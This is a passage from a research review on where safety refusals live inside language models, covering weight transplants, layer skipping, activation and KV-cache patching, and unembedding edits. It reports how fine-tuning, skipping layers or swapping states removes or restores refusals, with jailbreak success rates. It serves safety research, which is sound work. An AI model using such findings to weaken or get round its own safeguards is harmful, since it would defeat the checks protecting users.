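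With α setting the strength of the edit, the new logits are

logits = W_U (I − αVVᵀ) h

where I is the identity matrix. The formula has two equivalent readings. Multiplying the bracket by h first gives an edited state and the original matrix. Multiplying W_U by the bracket first gives an edited matrix and the original state.

The earlier toy model with task and harm coordinates shows the equivalence. After its rank-one edit, a harmful request with the state (3, 2) gives "Sorry" a logit of 4, because the row for "Sorry" is (0, 2). Halving the state's harm coordinate gives (3, 1) and lowers the "Sorry" logit to 2. Keeping the original state and halving the "Sorry" row to (0, 1) also lowers the logit to 2, so it is impossible to tell from the logits alone whether the state or the row changed.

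He and colleagues compared their method with LoRA-DPO, which uses the same pairs to train small corrections to the attention and MLP matrices and leaves W_U frozen. The table shows the percentage of requests each model answered.

| Model | Harmless, original | Harmless, HeadEdit | Harmless, LoRA-DPO | Harmful, original | Harmful, HeadEdit | Harmful, LoRA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.3 | 72.2 | 67.9 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 25.0 |
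| Gemma-3-4B | 63.4 | 69.5 | 84.7 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.8 | 93.1 | 99.5 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 58.5 |

LoRA-DPO changed only the layers, yet it nearly doubled the share of harmful requests that Llama answered. So preference training can alter refusals a great deal without changing the unembedding matrix, W_U. However, these models had already learned to refuse, and the preference pairs taught them to refuse less. Safety training has to teach models to refuse more, and when developers train every weight, part of that effect may come from changes to W_U.

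The two methods changed the logits in different ways. The cosine similarity between their changes was 0.19 in Qwen and 0.29 in Gemma. Only 6.9% of LoRA-DPO's change in Qwen, and 11.8% in Gemma, lay in the directions that HeadEdit can affect. (These are shares of the squared length of the change.)

But the original model's position along eight of HeadEdit's directions explained 57% of the variation in LoRA-DPO's logit changes on new prompts in Qwen and 43% in Gemma. This suggests that LoRA-DPO responds to distinctions already present in the original model's final state, but turns them into different logit changes.

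The original final state depends on every layer, so this result can't show at what depth LoRA-DPO acts. The eight numbers could also predict its effect only because they identify the kind of request. He and colleagues caution that their result doesn't establish DPO uses these directions.

### Exchanging only the unembedding matrix

The most direct way to test whether safety training placed refusal in the unembedding matrix is to swap that matrix between a base model and its aligned version. None of the studies above did this. Miyashita compared matrices without scoring refusals, and HeadEdit edits the readout of a single model. The Llama-2 output matrix was retrained, so it wasn't the one that Meta's training had produced.

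The exchange creates two hybrid models, one with the base layers and the aligned matrix, and one with the aligned layers and the base matrix. Researchers would then give the same harmful and harmless requests to the hybrids and the two original models, and judge the complete answers. The table shows the refusal rates that three explanations predict for the harmful requests.

| Layers | Unembedding matrix | Change is in the matrix | Change is in the layers | Both changes are necessary |
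|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | Low | Low | Low |
| Base | Aligned | High | Low | Low |
| Aligned | Base | Low | High | Low |
| Aligned | Aligned | High | High | High |

If both hybrids refused often, either change would be enough by itself.

In a model with tied embeddings, the researcher has to keep the original matrix for reading the input, so that the exchange affects only the output. The learned weights of the final normalisation scale each dimension just before W_U is applied, so training could put the same change in either place. Running the test with and without moving those weights would show whether they affect the result. A hybrid might also fail to refuse because its parts no longer work together, so researchers should check how well it predicts ordinary text.

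Replacing only some rows of the base model's unembedding matrix with the aligned model's could distinguish suppression from promotion. If the base model starts refusing when given the aligned rows for "Sorry" and similar openings, training changed the matrix to promote refusals. If it starts refusing only when given the aligned rows for "Sure" or for hazardous words, training changed the matrix to suppress those words.

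Subtracting the base model's unembedding matrix from the aligned model's can show beforehand whether exchanging them is worth testing. Llama-3.1-8B's states have 4,096 dimensions, so its normalised final state has a length of about 64 before the learned weights are applied. If no row differs by more than 0.01 between the two matrices, exchanging them can change a logit by at most about 0.64. That could change which token ranks first when the top logits are close, but it couldn't reverse a lead of 5 logits.

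## Transplanting weights and skipping layers

Comparing two models' weights shows how much training changed each part, but not whether the change affects refusals. Researchers can test this with a transplant, in which they copy some weights from an aligned model into a less aligned counterpart and check whether the hybrid refuses harmful requests. They can also skip some of the aligned model's layers to find out which ones it needs in order to refuse.

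The two experiments can point to different layers. Suppose that on a harmful request, layer 10 writes a signal r into the residual stream, and layer 25 adds 2r to the gap between the logits of "Sorry" and "Sure". The rest of the network contributes −4 to that gap. Safety training raised r from 1 to 3 by changing layer 10, and left layer 25 unchanged.

| Model | Signal r | Added by layer 25 | Logit gap | Result |
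|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less aligned partner | 1 | 2 | −2 | Answers |
| Partner with the aligned layer 10 | 3 | 6 | 2 | Refuses |
| Partner with the aligned layer 25 | 1 | 2 | −2 | Answers |
| Aligned model without layer 25 | 3 | 0 | −4 | Answers |

Transplanting layer 25 has no effect because its weights are the same in both models, but the aligned model can't refuse without it. A layer can therefore be necessary for refusal even if safety training didn't change it.

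### Refusals restored by a transplant

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) transplanted weights between the two models in each of two pairs. The 28-layer Qwen pair consists of an aligned model, RealSafe-R1-7B, and the reasoning model it was fine-tuned from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) describes the safety training as supervised fine-tuning on 15,000 examples of reasoning about safety, which DeepSeek-R1 generated under instructions to behave safely. The 32-layer Llama pair consists of a safety-tuned model, saferlhf_ultra_sft, and a partner that *Localizing Safety Alignment* identifies as Llama-3.1-8B.

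The researchers took 30 harmful requests from each of TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, keeping only requests that the aligned model refused and its partner answered. They read every hybrid's answers and counted the explicit refusals by hand. The table gives the counts out of 30 for the three benchmarks, in that order.

| Weights transplanted | Qwen pair | Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
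| Middle five layers | 8, 2, 11 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Last five layers | 4, 2, 7 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First half | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |
| All attention | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All MLPs | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |

The last five layers alone restored few refusals in the Qwen pair and none in the Llama pair. This is evidence against the idea that safety training made its important changes only in the last few layers of these models.

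The results for the broader claim about late layers differ between the two pairs. Nearly all the effect in the Llama pair came from the first half of the network, while in the Qwen pair the second half had at least as much effect as the first. When Zong and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment on 100 new harmful prompts, the second half restored 44 refusals, the first half 24 and the last five layers only 8. Changes in the second half can therefore cause many refusals even when those layers receive states from the less aligned partner's first half.

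The all-MLP transplant restored the most refusals in both pairs. On the 100 new prompts it restored 61, compared with 8 for the attention transplant. This fits Weng and colleagues' finding that MLPs write most of the evidence for refusal. But the MLPs also contain about seven times as many weights as the attention heads in the Qwen model and about four times as many in Llama, so some of the advantage may come from transplanting more of the network.

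The same transplant also made the Qwen model worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The all-MLP hybrid refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, while no other hybrid in that comparison refused more than 7.

### The unembedding matrix stayed in place

The all-MLP hybrids received only the three weight matrices of each MLP and kept their partner's unembedding matrix, W_U. Their refusals, including those to 27 of 30 AdvBench prompts in the Qwen pair, therefore didn't require a change to W_U.

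W_U could still have contributed to the refusals that the all-MLP hybrids failed to restore. A hybrid with all the aligned attention and MLP weights and the partner's W_U would test this, but Zong and colleagues don't report one. Their experiment also doesn't show whether the aligned W_U would be enough by itself to restore refusals.

### How strong is the case for layers 8 to 11?

To locate the effect more precisely, Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers. Starting from the less aligned model in each pair, they repeatedly added whichever aligned block gave the most refusals. For both pairs and on all three benchmarks, the first block added was layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0), about a third of the way through each network.

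If each search had picked its first block at random, the chance of all six picking the same one would be about 1 in 25,000. The searches within a pair aren't independent, because they use the same two models and similar requests, but the agreement is still some evidence. Du and colleagues also found that refusal directions worked best at layer 11 in Llama-3.1-8B.

But the block's lead over its rivals was very small.

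| Test | Layers 8–11 alone | Best other block alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen pair, TwinPrompt | 7 of 30 | 6 |
| Qwen pair, SGXSTest | 3 of 30 | 3 |
| Qwen pair, AdvBench | 10 of 30 | 9 |
| Llama pair, TwinPrompt | 2 of 30 | 1 |
| Llama pair, SGXSTest | 0 of 30 | 0 |
| Llama pair, AdvBench | 1 of 30 | 0 |
| Qwen pair, new prompts | 13 of 100 | 11 |

When blocks tied, the researchers chose the one with more answers that were safe but not refusals. In the test with 100 new prompts, layers 20 to 23, which are in the last third of the network, came second.

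The models chose their words with some randomness, so the same hybrid can give different counts on different runs. In another test, Zong and colleagues added the seven Qwen blocks in three different orders and tested each hybrid on harmless prompts from OR-Bench. The three final hybrids, with all seven blocks in place, were identical, but they refused 3, 3 and 6 of 30 prompts. This gap of 3 is larger than any lead in the table.

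The researchers also report that adding an aligned block sometimes reduced refusals. On TwinPrompt, for example, six Qwen blocks produced 24 refusals and all seven produced 19. Chance could explain some of this drop. The search keeps the best-scoring option at each step, so it tends to select lucky runs, but at the last step there is only one block left to add. On the 100 new prompts, the corresponding drop was only from 64 to 61.

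The evidence that the blocks work together is better. In the Llama pair, the eight blocks produced 3 refusals in total on TwinPrompt when tested one at a time, but 21 when tested together. No single four-layer block accounts for refusal in that model. Layers 8 to 11 may well contribute more than the others, but a change spread over many MLPs would explain the results at least as well.

### The choice of prompts and partners

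Zong and colleagues kept only requests that the partner had answered, but because of the randomness, it might have refused some of them on another attempt. They don't report rerunning the unmodified partner. On the 100 new prompts, transplanting the first five layers, the middle five, the last five or all the attention weights gave 8 refusals each time. This is what we'd expect if those transplants did nothing and the partner refused about 8% of the requests on a second try. The hybrids could also write up to 2,000 tokens, compared with 1,200 when the researchers selected the prompts, which left more room for reasoning that could lead to a refusal.

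The selection also leaves out every request that both models refuse. The result of 27 refusals out of 30 on AdvBench therefore applies only to refusals that safety training added, and doesn't show how the partner model produces its own refusals.

Neither pair is a clean comparison between a base model and its aligned version. The Qwen partner had already learned to reason and answer questions. RealSafe-R1-7B also writes out its reasoning about safety before answering, so a transplanted weight could lead to a refusal by changing that reasoning rather than by acting directly on the refusal words.

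The paper doesn't make clear which model was the partner in the Llama pair. It calls the partner "Llama-3.1-8B", which normally means the base model, but says the aligned model came from the Instruct version. If the partner was the base model, the transplanted weights carried the effects of all of Meta's post-training, including the ability to follow instructions. If it was the Instruct model, it had already learned to refuse, and the experiment concerns only a later round of fine-tuning.

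### Skipping layers in the second half

Some models save computation by skipping layers for tokens that seem not to need them. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) tested how this affects safety by comparing Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, with FlexiDepth, a version that always runs layers 1 to 16 but can skip layers 17 to 32. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely, according to an automatic judge.

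| Benchmark | Full model | With layer skipping |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 0.32 | 1.60 |
| HarmBench | 3.77 | 11.95 |
| JailbreakBench attacks | 4.50 | 41.00 |
| WildJailbreak | 8.33 | 41.67 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.00 | 55.44 |

The second half of the network therefore matters a great deal for refusing disguised requests. But FlexiDepth still gave safe answers to about 88% of HarmBench requests without a jailbreak. It doesn't skip every late layer on every token, so the layers it does run may be enough for these easier requests.

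Li and Harris then ran all the layers during only one phase of the process. Doing so while the model read the prompt cut unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 41.67% to 9.6%. Doing so only while it wrote the answer cut them to 36.4%, and doing both cut them to 7.6%, close to the full model's rate. (The restored rates can't be fractions of the 96 requests that the 8.33% and 41.67% figures seem to come from, so the samples may differ.)

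If the late layers mainly blocked harmful words as the model wrote its answer, restoring those layers during writing should have helped more. But the model predicts the first token of its answer at the end of the prompt, so the late layers could still be producing a refusal at that point.

The researchers also restored one layer at a time. The percentages suggest that this was a small test of 32 prompts. FlexiDepth answered 50.0% of them unsafely. Restoring layer 18 or 20 while the model processed the prompt reduced this to 21.9%, but restoring layer 23 reduced it only to 46.9%, and layer 32 had no effect. The layers that helped most were just past the middle of the network.

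Skipping layers doesn't seem to stop the model from recognising harmful requests. A simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless prompts at layer 16 with an AUROC of 0.946. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model gave a harmful answer even though a classifier at layer 20 labelled the prompt harmful. The later layers must therefore use this information for the model to refuse.

A single later layer rarely determines whether the model refuses, though. Li and Harris compared answers to the same prompt with one layer run or skipped, and counted a change only when two automatic judges agreed. Skipping one layer turned 6 of 176 refusals (about 3%) into harmful answers. Running a skipped layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Other layers may compensate when one is missing, as they do in GPT-2 Small.

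### Late layers that did not change

These results are compatible with the transplant results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needs layers in its second half to refuse many jailbreaks, but safety training need not have changed those layers. In Zong and colleagues' Llama pair, the hybrid with an aligned first half took layers 16 to 31 from the less aligned partner and refused 18 of the 30 TwinPrompt requests. Late layers without the aligned model's changes could turn a difference in the earlier layers into a refusal, as in the toy example.

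That hybrid refused only 2 of the 30 SGXSTest requests and 10 of the 30 on AdvBench, so unchanged late layers aren't always enough. Training can also affect how the later layers respond to a signal. When Du and colleagues added the base model's refusal direction to the version of Llama-3.1-8B with supervised fine-tuning alone, the model refused 85% of the time. The same direction had little effect on the Instruct version. They suggest that DPO may have made the Instruct model less inclined to refuse.

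### Does skipping simply damage the model?

A model that loses layers may stop refusing because it gets worse at everything. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, permanently removed two to seven layers from four small instruction-tuned models, mostly from the second half. Refusal rates on unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. The models also kept at most 7% of their original score in maths and 5% in function calling (writing correct commands for other software). Lost refusals in such damaged models are weak evidence about where refusal happens.

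The way Dhoka and colleagues measured refusals makes this worse. They searched for stock phrases, so a garbled answer would count as a failure to refuse. They didn't judge whether answers without those phrases were harmful.

FlexiDepth suffered much less damage. Its accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 70.4% to 65.7%, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 67.0% to 65.5%. It got stuck repeating itself on 4% of the WildJailbreak requests. Li and Harris also tested a version of the same model with 8 of its 32 layers permanently removed, which solved only 2% of the maths problems and repeated itself on 98% of the WildJailbreak requests. General damage probably can't explain most of FlexiDepth's increase in unsafe answers.

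FlexiDepth also wrongly refused more harmless requests on XSTest, up from 4.4% to 12.0%. The model seems to have become worse at matching its response to the request. If skipping layers had only switched off a late filter, these refusals should have fallen.

Li and Harris also show that which layers run can matter more than how many. Their system, SafeDepth, has a small component that decides which layers each token skips. Training this component on the safety of complete answers reduced unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 46.8% to 30.2% and wrongful refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 4.0%. The underlying model's weights stayed frozen, and computation rose by about 5%.

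Removing weights can even increase refusals. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that targeted pruning raised the refusal rate on one test set from 55.7% to 93.2%. Repairing a damaged model's other abilities doesn't necessarily restore its refusals. When Dhoka and colleagues retrained their shortened Qwen model without safety examples, it recovered 58% of its function-calling score but refused only 50% of unsafe prompts, compared with 97% before they removed any layers. The retraining examples may also have encouraged it to comply.

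### What the late layers write

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, argue that late MLPs cause harmful output. They paired each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one, such as instructions for making a bomb and for making a cake. They then replaced the activations of one component on the harmful prompt with its activations on the harmless prompt, and computed

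indirect effect = D(harmful, harmless) − D(harmful after replacement, harmless)

D is the distance between two sets of next-token probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. A positive effect means the replacement moved the model's prediction towards its prediction for the harmless prompt. In six Qwen and Llama models, late layers and late MLPs had the largest positive effects. The last layer had a negative effect, which the researchers interpret as a sign that this layer acts as a gate between refusing and complying.

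Four of the six were base models, and they showed the same general pattern. In Qwen2.5-7B, the late MLPs had effects of about 0.15 in both the base and Instruct versions, so their importance in that model doesn't seem to come from safety training. In Llama-3.2-3B, the effect was about 0.01 in the base version and 0.05 in the Instruct version.

The measure has little to do with refusal, since a model will predict different words after "bomb" and "cake" even if it never refuses anything. In the one example that Ganguli and Moraffah describe in detail, the Instruct model's most likely next token was "calor" before the replacement and "shelter" after it in two of the layers, and neither word begins a refusal or a set of instructions.

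The negative effect in the last layer is also hard to reconcile with the method as described. Replacing the whole state after the last layer should reproduce the harmless prompt's prediction exactly, which would give the largest possible positive effect. Mismatched token positions between prompts of different lengths might explain the result. Until someone explains the negative effect, it is poor evidence for a gate. The paper does score complete answers in a separate test, where steering three late layers towards harmless states improved the model's defence against harmful prompts by only about 4%.

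Late layers may have more influence on how a model refuses. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned model with 42 layers. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that are more active on harmful requests than on ordinary questions, then switched these features off in one layer at a time. The table shows how a language model classified the answers to 20 harmful requests.

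| Layer where features were off | Formal refusal | Softer deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 20 | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| 31 | 75% | 15% | 10% |

At layer 31, many answers changed from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". The features at that layer were also associated with apologies and warnings, while those at layer 9 concerned procedures such as step-by-step guides. This suggests that layer 31 helps word the refusal. But layers 20 and 31 differ by only three answers in the "Neither" column, and the researchers tested just three of the 42 layers.

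The wording also depends on what the late layers receive. Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful requests at layer 20 while the model answered questions about its own hidden instructions. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but it now described the questions as harmful or illegal. Words and phrases from their list of safety language rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 when they added a random direction of the same size. The list includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the rise reflects more formulaic refusals. The later layers' weights did not change, so the change in wording came entirely from the altered state at layer 20.

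## Swapping late layers and states between a base model and its aligned version

If safety training built a self-contained filter in the late layers, those layers should cause refusals even when they receive states from the base model's earlier layers. Researchers can test this by running one model's late layers on states from the other. Most of these experiments measure instruction following or other trained behaviours rather than refusal, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

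### Tuned models settle on a prediction later

In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou measured how far each layer's prediction is from the model's own final prediction. For layer ℓ in a model with L layers,

gap_ℓ = Σ p_ℓ(t) × ln(p_ℓ(t) / p_L(t)), summed over all tokens t

Here p_ℓ(t) is the probability that a logit lens or tuned lens gives token t at layer ℓ, and p_L(t) is the token's final probability. This is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, measured in nats. For example, if a layer gives two tokens 50% each and the final prediction is 90% to 10%, the divergence is 0.51 nats.

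In six pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model stayed further from its final prediction until late in the network than the pretrained model did. Because tuned models' greater final confidence could cause this difference, Zhou compared positions where both models had similar final confidence. The tuned models' late layers were still further from the final prediction, by 0.425 nats with the logit lens and 0.762 with the tuned lens. When both models processed the same answers, the difference was 1.181 nats with the chat template and 0.549 without it.

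To find out which layers cause the delay, Zhou swapped MLPs between the models in five of the pairs. Each swap covered about 40% of the layers, such as layers 19 to 31 of Llama-3.1-8B (counting from 0). The table shows the average change in the gap, measured over the last fifth of the layers.

| Exchange | Early MLPs | Middle MLPs | Late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned MLPs put into the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
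| Base MLPs put into the tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

Random changes of matched size in the late layers added only 0.003 nats, while the tuned MLPs added 0.327 in the same test. The effect therefore depends on what the late MLPs learned, not just on disturbing layers close to the output.

A follow-up in the paper's appendix weakens half of this result. Putting the tuned late MLPs into base models added only 0.070 nats to their gap, with a confidence interval that included zero. Putting the base late MLPs into tuned models still removed 0.625 nats, but the same exchange just before the late window removed 0.384. So there is good evidence that tuned models need their late MLPs to show the full delay, but weak evidence that those MLPs can create it in a base model.

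Zhou also tested whether the late MLPs affect written answers, using Gemma 3 4B because it had the largest combined effects. Replacing the tuned model's late MLPs with the base model's lowered its score for writing like an assistant from 4.73 to 3.93. Replacing the early MLPs instead gave a score of 4.75. In blind comparisons, the judge preferred the unmodified model 94.7% of the time on assistant style and 93.3% on safety and formatting. The late-MLP hybrid remained generally capable, as its accuracy fell from 51.7% to 48.3% on 60 general-knowledge questions and rose from 85.0% to 92.5% on 40 reasoning problems.

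The comparison combines safety and formatting, so it can't show whether the hybrid refused less. The share of answers in the requested format fell from 57.4% to 41.2%, which could explain much of the judge's preference. Zhou presents Gemma as a single case study and doesn't claim that late MLPs form a self-contained module or that the effect begins at a sharp boundary.

The gap also doesn't show which tokens change places, so it can't distinguish promoting a refusal from suppressing a harmful answer.

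### Four combinations of state and late layers

Late MLPs might matter only because earlier layers give them the right input. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tests this by running each model's late layers on each model's earlier state.

The base and tuned models start from the same prompt and always choose their most probable token. At the first position where they disagree, the test compares the two tokens they chose:

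Y(U, L) = logit of the tuned model's token − logit of the base model's token

U is the state that enters the late layers, and L is the set of late layers that processes it. Each can come from either model, which gives four values of Y. The effect of replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned ones is then

Δ_base = Y(U_base, L_tuned) − Y(U_base, L_base)

on the base model's state, and

Δ_tuned = Y(U_tuned, L_tuned) − Y(U_tuned, L_base)

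on the tuned model's state. The interaction is the difference between these effects:

C = Δ_tuned − Δ_base

Zhou replaces the state at every token position, and the late layers then compute their own attention from the new states. So nothing from the other model's early layers can reach the late layers by another route.

All four runs also need the same readout. If each set of late layers kept its own unembedding matrix, swapping the layers would swap the matrix too, and Δ would mix their effects. Zhou uses the tuned model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix throughout. Using the base model's readout instead changes the average interaction from 1.680 to 1.704, so the choice hardly matters. Because the readout is fixed, the test can't measure the effect of a change to the unembedding matrix itself.

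The table shows the results that different kinds of change would produce, followed by the average for five model pairs: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. The late layers start about 60% of the way through each model.

| Where training changed the layers | Δ_base | Δ_tuned | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the late layers | Large | Equally large | 0 |
| Only before the late layers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
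| In both, with the late change relying on the earlier one | Smaller | Larger | Positive |
| Measured average, in logits | 0.759 | 2.439 | 1.680 |

The tuned late layers have about a third of their usual effect when they receive the base model's state (0.759 / 2.439 ≈ 0.31). They roughly double the odds of the tuned model's token against the base model's token, compared with an elevenfold increase on the tuned model's own state. This means training also changed earlier layers. If it had changed only the late layers, both models would have the same state at the boundary, and Δ_base and Δ_tuned would be equal.

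The interaction is positive in all five pairs, from 1.253 in Llama to 2.534 in Mistral. It stays positive when the late section starts later, averaging 0.843 with the boundary at 90% of the depth and 0.340 when only the last layer is swapped. If alignment had changed only the last tenth of the layers, the interaction at the 90% boundary would be zero.

It would be wrong to conclude that the early layers produce the other two thirds of the tuned behaviour. Rearranging the formula gives

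C = [Y(U_tuned, L_tuned) − Y(U_base, L_tuned)] − [Y(U_tuned, L_base) − Y(U_base, L_base)]

which is how much more the earlier state matters when tuned late layers process it. The same 1.680 logits describe both the late layers' dependence on the state and the state's dependence on the late layers, so they belong to neither part alone.

Putting in the tuned late layers changed the top token in 48.6% of cases when they received the base state and 52.9% when they received the tuned state. These changes made the tuned model's token the top one in 22.3% of all cases with the base state, fewer than half of the changes, and in 51.3% with the tuned state, nearly all of them. The tuned late layers therefore still change many predictions when they receive the base state, but often to a token that neither model ranked first.

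### How far the averages apply to refusal

These averages pool 600 prompts, made up of 300 conversations, 150 formatting tasks and 150 safety prompts, and only half of the safety prompts are harmful requests. The averages therefore can't show whether refusal follows the general pattern. Even if harmful requests had an interaction of zero, an average of 1.92 on the other prompts would produce the overall 1.680.

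Even on a harmful request, the models might first differ on something other than refusal, such as whether to begin with a line break. The prompts also lacked the chat template. Zhao and colleagues found that models refuse less without the template's formatting tokens, so some tuned models in this test may have been less likely to refuse than usual.

The test therefore provides good evidence about instruction tuning in general. It would provide better evidence about safety training if researchers ran it on harmful requests with the template and restricted it to positions where one model starts to refuse and the other starts to answer.

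### A late change that works on either state

Training can change late layers substantially without making their effect depend on the earlier layers they were trained with. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to solve maths problems. On maths prompts, its late layers raised the logit of its own token relative to the base model's token by 3.430 on the base model's state and 3.275 on its own state. The interaction of −0.154 is too small to distinguish from zero. The positive interactions in instruction-tuned models therefore aren't an inevitable result of combining two networks.

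The interaction varied widely among other models trained from the same base, measured on a shared set of 1,400 prompts. It was 1.570 for Meta's Instruct version. For Tulu, an open assistant model, it was 0.458 after supervised fine-tuning, 1.732 after DPO and 2.202 at the end of training. Zhou warns against assigning each increase to a training stage, so these figures don't establish that preference training makes late layers more dependent on earlier ones. Each checkpoint also has its own set of disagreements with the base model, so the comparison covers different tokens.

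Further training alone doesn't create a positive interaction. When Zhou continued training the base model on code or biomedical text, the interactions on the shared prompts were −0.002 and 0.018.

Zhou tested one possible cause of the differences by using LoRA to train two versions of a model to give the same answers in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and reversed text. One version received ordinary instructions specifying the format. The other received meaningless codes such as "DAX" and had to learn which format each code stood for. The example problems, target answers and amount of training were the same for both versions.

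Both versions chose the right format at least 99.8% of the time. Yet the interaction was higher with the codes, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it was higher in all six pairs of training runs. The individual values varied a lot. In Llama, the interaction was negative in all three runs with ordinary instructions and in two of the three with codes, so learning a new code doesn't always make late layers rely on their own model's earlier state.

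Zhou tentatively suggests that the tuned late layers can use the base model's state for a familiar instruction because the base model already represents the instruction's meaning. On this account, the base model doesn't represent the meaning of a new code, so training has to teach earlier layers to interpret it.

It is an open question whether refusal relies on a representation the base model already has or on a new one that safety training creates. Arditi and colleagues suggest that safety training reuses an existing representation. They took refusal directions from chat models and compared them with the corresponding base models' states. The base models' states had high cosine similarity with the direction on harmful prompts and low similarity on harmless ones, much like the chat models' states. Tuned late layers might therefore find some of the information they need in a base model's state,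 although a similar direction doesn't guarantee that they can use it.

### Restoring a refusal that fine-tuning removed

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) measures refusal itself. It uses an intact Llama-3.1-8B model that refuses harmful requests and a copy that stopped refusing after fine-tuning on a few samples. The experiment puts the intact model's state into the copy at one layer, and the copy's later layers compute the output from it. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the copy then refused, as a range over three runs.

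| Prompt that produced the intact model's state | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 23 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same harmful prompt | 0 | 15–75 | 90–95 | 95–97 | 93–95 |
| A different harmful prompt | 0 | 15–47 | 47–55 | 47–57 | 90–95 |
| A harmless prompt | 0–3 | 5–10 | 0–7 | 0–3 | 0 |

The copy refused nothing on its own, but when given the intact state at layer 18, just over halfway through the network, it refused at close to the ceiling rate of 93% to 95%. So the copy's late layers could still write refusals after fine-tuning. A state from layer 10 didn't help, which suggests that the damaging changes were mostly between layers 10 and 18.

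The harmless prompts serve as a control, ruling out the possibility that the copy refuses simply because a foreign state disrupts it. By layer 27, a state from a different harmful prompt worked almost as well as one from the same prompt, perhaps because it already encoded the opening of a refusal that would suit either request.

This experiment tests how fine-tuning makes a model lose its refusals. Fine-tuning could break any step in the process that produces them, so the layers where refusals are lost may differ from the layers where safety training created them.

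*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers evidence for a later location. It compares a safe model with a version fine-tuned on harmless data, which can also weaken refusals. Swapping the models' last-layer states determined whether refusal or compliance tokens had the higher logits. But almost any difference between the models would show up this close to the output.

The same paper used Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes to a weight affect a model's predictions. The largest safety-specific change in this measure was in the output matrices of the last MLPs. This supports a role for late layers, though a change in a matrix's input can make the matrix more influential even if its weights stay the same.

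In that study's logit lens readings, the refusal signal was still present in the late layers after the harmless fine-tuning, but compliance tokens scored higher. A model could therefore stop refusing because other words outcompete refusal words, without suppressing them.

### A peak in the middle layers

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) reports that alignment depends on the middle layers of the network. Chaudhury compared Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, with its Instruct version on 80 pairs of human-rated answers. He put the Instruct model's state into the base model one layer at a time, then measured how much more probable the preferred answer became relative to the rejected one. The effect was largest in the middle layers, especially layer 8 (counting from 0), and small in the early and late layers.

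Taken at face value, this contradicts a late filter, but the small effect of patching late layers is puzzling. Replacing the base model's entire last state with the Instruct model's should give nearly the Instruct model's output. If that hardly changes the score, the two models must produce similar scores for the answers. A large effect from layer 8 would then mean that the hybrid behaves unlike either model. Alternatively, the patches may have replaced only part of the state.

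Another weakness is that the score appears to use the total log probability of each answer, without adjusting for length. Chaudhury reports an average effect of about 160 at layer 9, which would mean that the relative probability of the two answers changed by a factor of e¹⁶⁰. If a patch lowered the log probability of every token by one nat, and the rejected answer was 160 tokens longer, the score would rise by 160 regardless of the answers' content. Patches of random noise had almost no effect, which is evidence that general damage is not the whole explanation.

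Chaudhury's supporting analysis used LASSO, a type of regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. It kept only layer 8, with a coefficient of −0.18, so larger differences between the models' states at that layer went with smaller gains. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the difference at layer 8 produces the aligned behaviour.

In the reverse exchange, putting base-model states into the Instruct model left its preferences mostly intact, as we'd expect if its own later layers were sufficient to produce them. The study tested one small model on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs and did not count refusals, so it is weak evidence for any location.

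### Behaviour stored at the prompt

A model can also prepare a trained behaviour before it starts generating text. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, tested this by swapping what models store about earlier tokens. For each earlier position, an attention head uses a key vector, which determines how much attention that position gets, and a value vector, which carries the information to copy. Software keeps these vectors in a KV cache so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

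Loos and Eberle used LoRA to teach instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models 12 behaviours separately, one of which was refusing harmless instructions. They then ran the original model on the trained model's cache, and the trained model on the original's cache.

Whether a model refused depended largely on which model had produced the cache. The original model refused harmless instructions when it used the trained model's cache, even though its own weights generated the answer. The trained model mostly stopped refusing when it used the original's cache. Answering in German and several other habits followed the same pattern. Skills such as extracting records into JSON generally didn't transfer to the original model, so they seem to need the trained weights during generation.

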